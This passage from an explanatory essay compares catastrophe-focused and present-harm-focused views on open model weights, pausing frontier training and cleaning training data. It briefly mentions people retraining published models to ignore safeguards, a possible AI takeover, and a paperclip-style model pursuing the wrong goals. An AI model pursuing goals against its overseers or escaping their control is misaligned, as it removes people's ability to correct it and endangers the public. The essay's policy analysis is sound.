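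The future-first objection is that a developer cannot take back a published model. If a company discovers that people are using its online model to design viruses, it can block them or shut the model down. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it can do neither, and some of them may train the model to ignore its safeguards. If publication is delayed for six months, the public loses six months of benefits, but publishing a dangerous model may do permanent damage. Kyle promised that the AI Security Institute would test models "open or closed", but if a model's weights are already public, a bad test result can only serve as a warning.

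People who put present harms first also disagree about open weights, because the maker of a nudification app can use a published image model. The European Union's new ban does not forbid open releases. Recital 12 says that when users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system and how it was released. A provider that published its weights may therefore have fewer corrections to make, because fewer are possible, which makes good safeguards before release more important.

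A company could publish its smaller models and let approved auditors examine the largest ones in private. This might satisfy the bias researchers, but the university in Nairobi would still depend on the company for the best models.

### Pausing frontier training

A pause in training would give alignment researchers more time before a dangerous system arrives. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by proposing four guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but did not ask for a general pause. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six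 weeks to make the model safer.

Six weeks may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment, but probably not to solve alignment. A company that waits alone also risks losing its lead to a rival that may be less careful. A six-week delay would use up three-quarters of an eight-week lead. A much longer pause would therefore need an agreement between companies, and probably between countries, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

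Many supporters of the present-first view object to the pause for a different reason. It would stop only the training of new frontier models, so a benefits office could go on using a biased fraud program throughout. Companies might even assign their idle engineers to selling existing models more widely. The pause would help some people, such as residents who do not want a new data centre to compete with them for water, and it would give regulators time to catch up. But a parliament that spent a whole session on a pause might not get around to dealing with the fraud program.

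The two sides could compromise by requiring independent audits, including tests for discrimination, before training resumes. The pause would then also help people whom AI is harming now. But every added condition gives another company or government a reason to refuse, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year may not want to risk the agreement over an audit of hiring software.

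### Cleaning the data

Cleaning training data may matter to both sides, though it is not alignment work. Recital 12 lists it among the measures that could prevent an AI system from producing intimate images without consent. Similar filters could remove instructions for making a deadly virus, which people who fear catastrophe would welcome. Neither kind of cleaning would give a model the right goals, and a model with the wrong goals, like the paperclip machine, could still learn everything it needed from inoffensive textbooks.

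Data cleaning can also harm people, since workers often have to look at the worst material to label it. A developer who cares about present harms should spend part of the budget on those workers' pay and counselling. The goals of cleaning can conflict, too. An engineer who deletes everyone's ethnicity from a set of job applications protects the applicants' privacy, but an auditor can no longer check directly whether a program trained on that data treats ethnic groups equally.

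The conflict over money is small at first and grows as the filtering of abusive images becomes more thorough. Suppose a cheap filter removes 90 per cent of these images, and each further percentage point costs as much as the filter itself. Even a developer who worries mainly about extinction should pay for the filter, since it prevents much harm for little money. Getting from 90 to 99 per cent would cost nine times as much as the filter. Someone who puts victims of abuse first may still want to continue, while someone who puts preventing catastrophe first would move the engineers to alignment.
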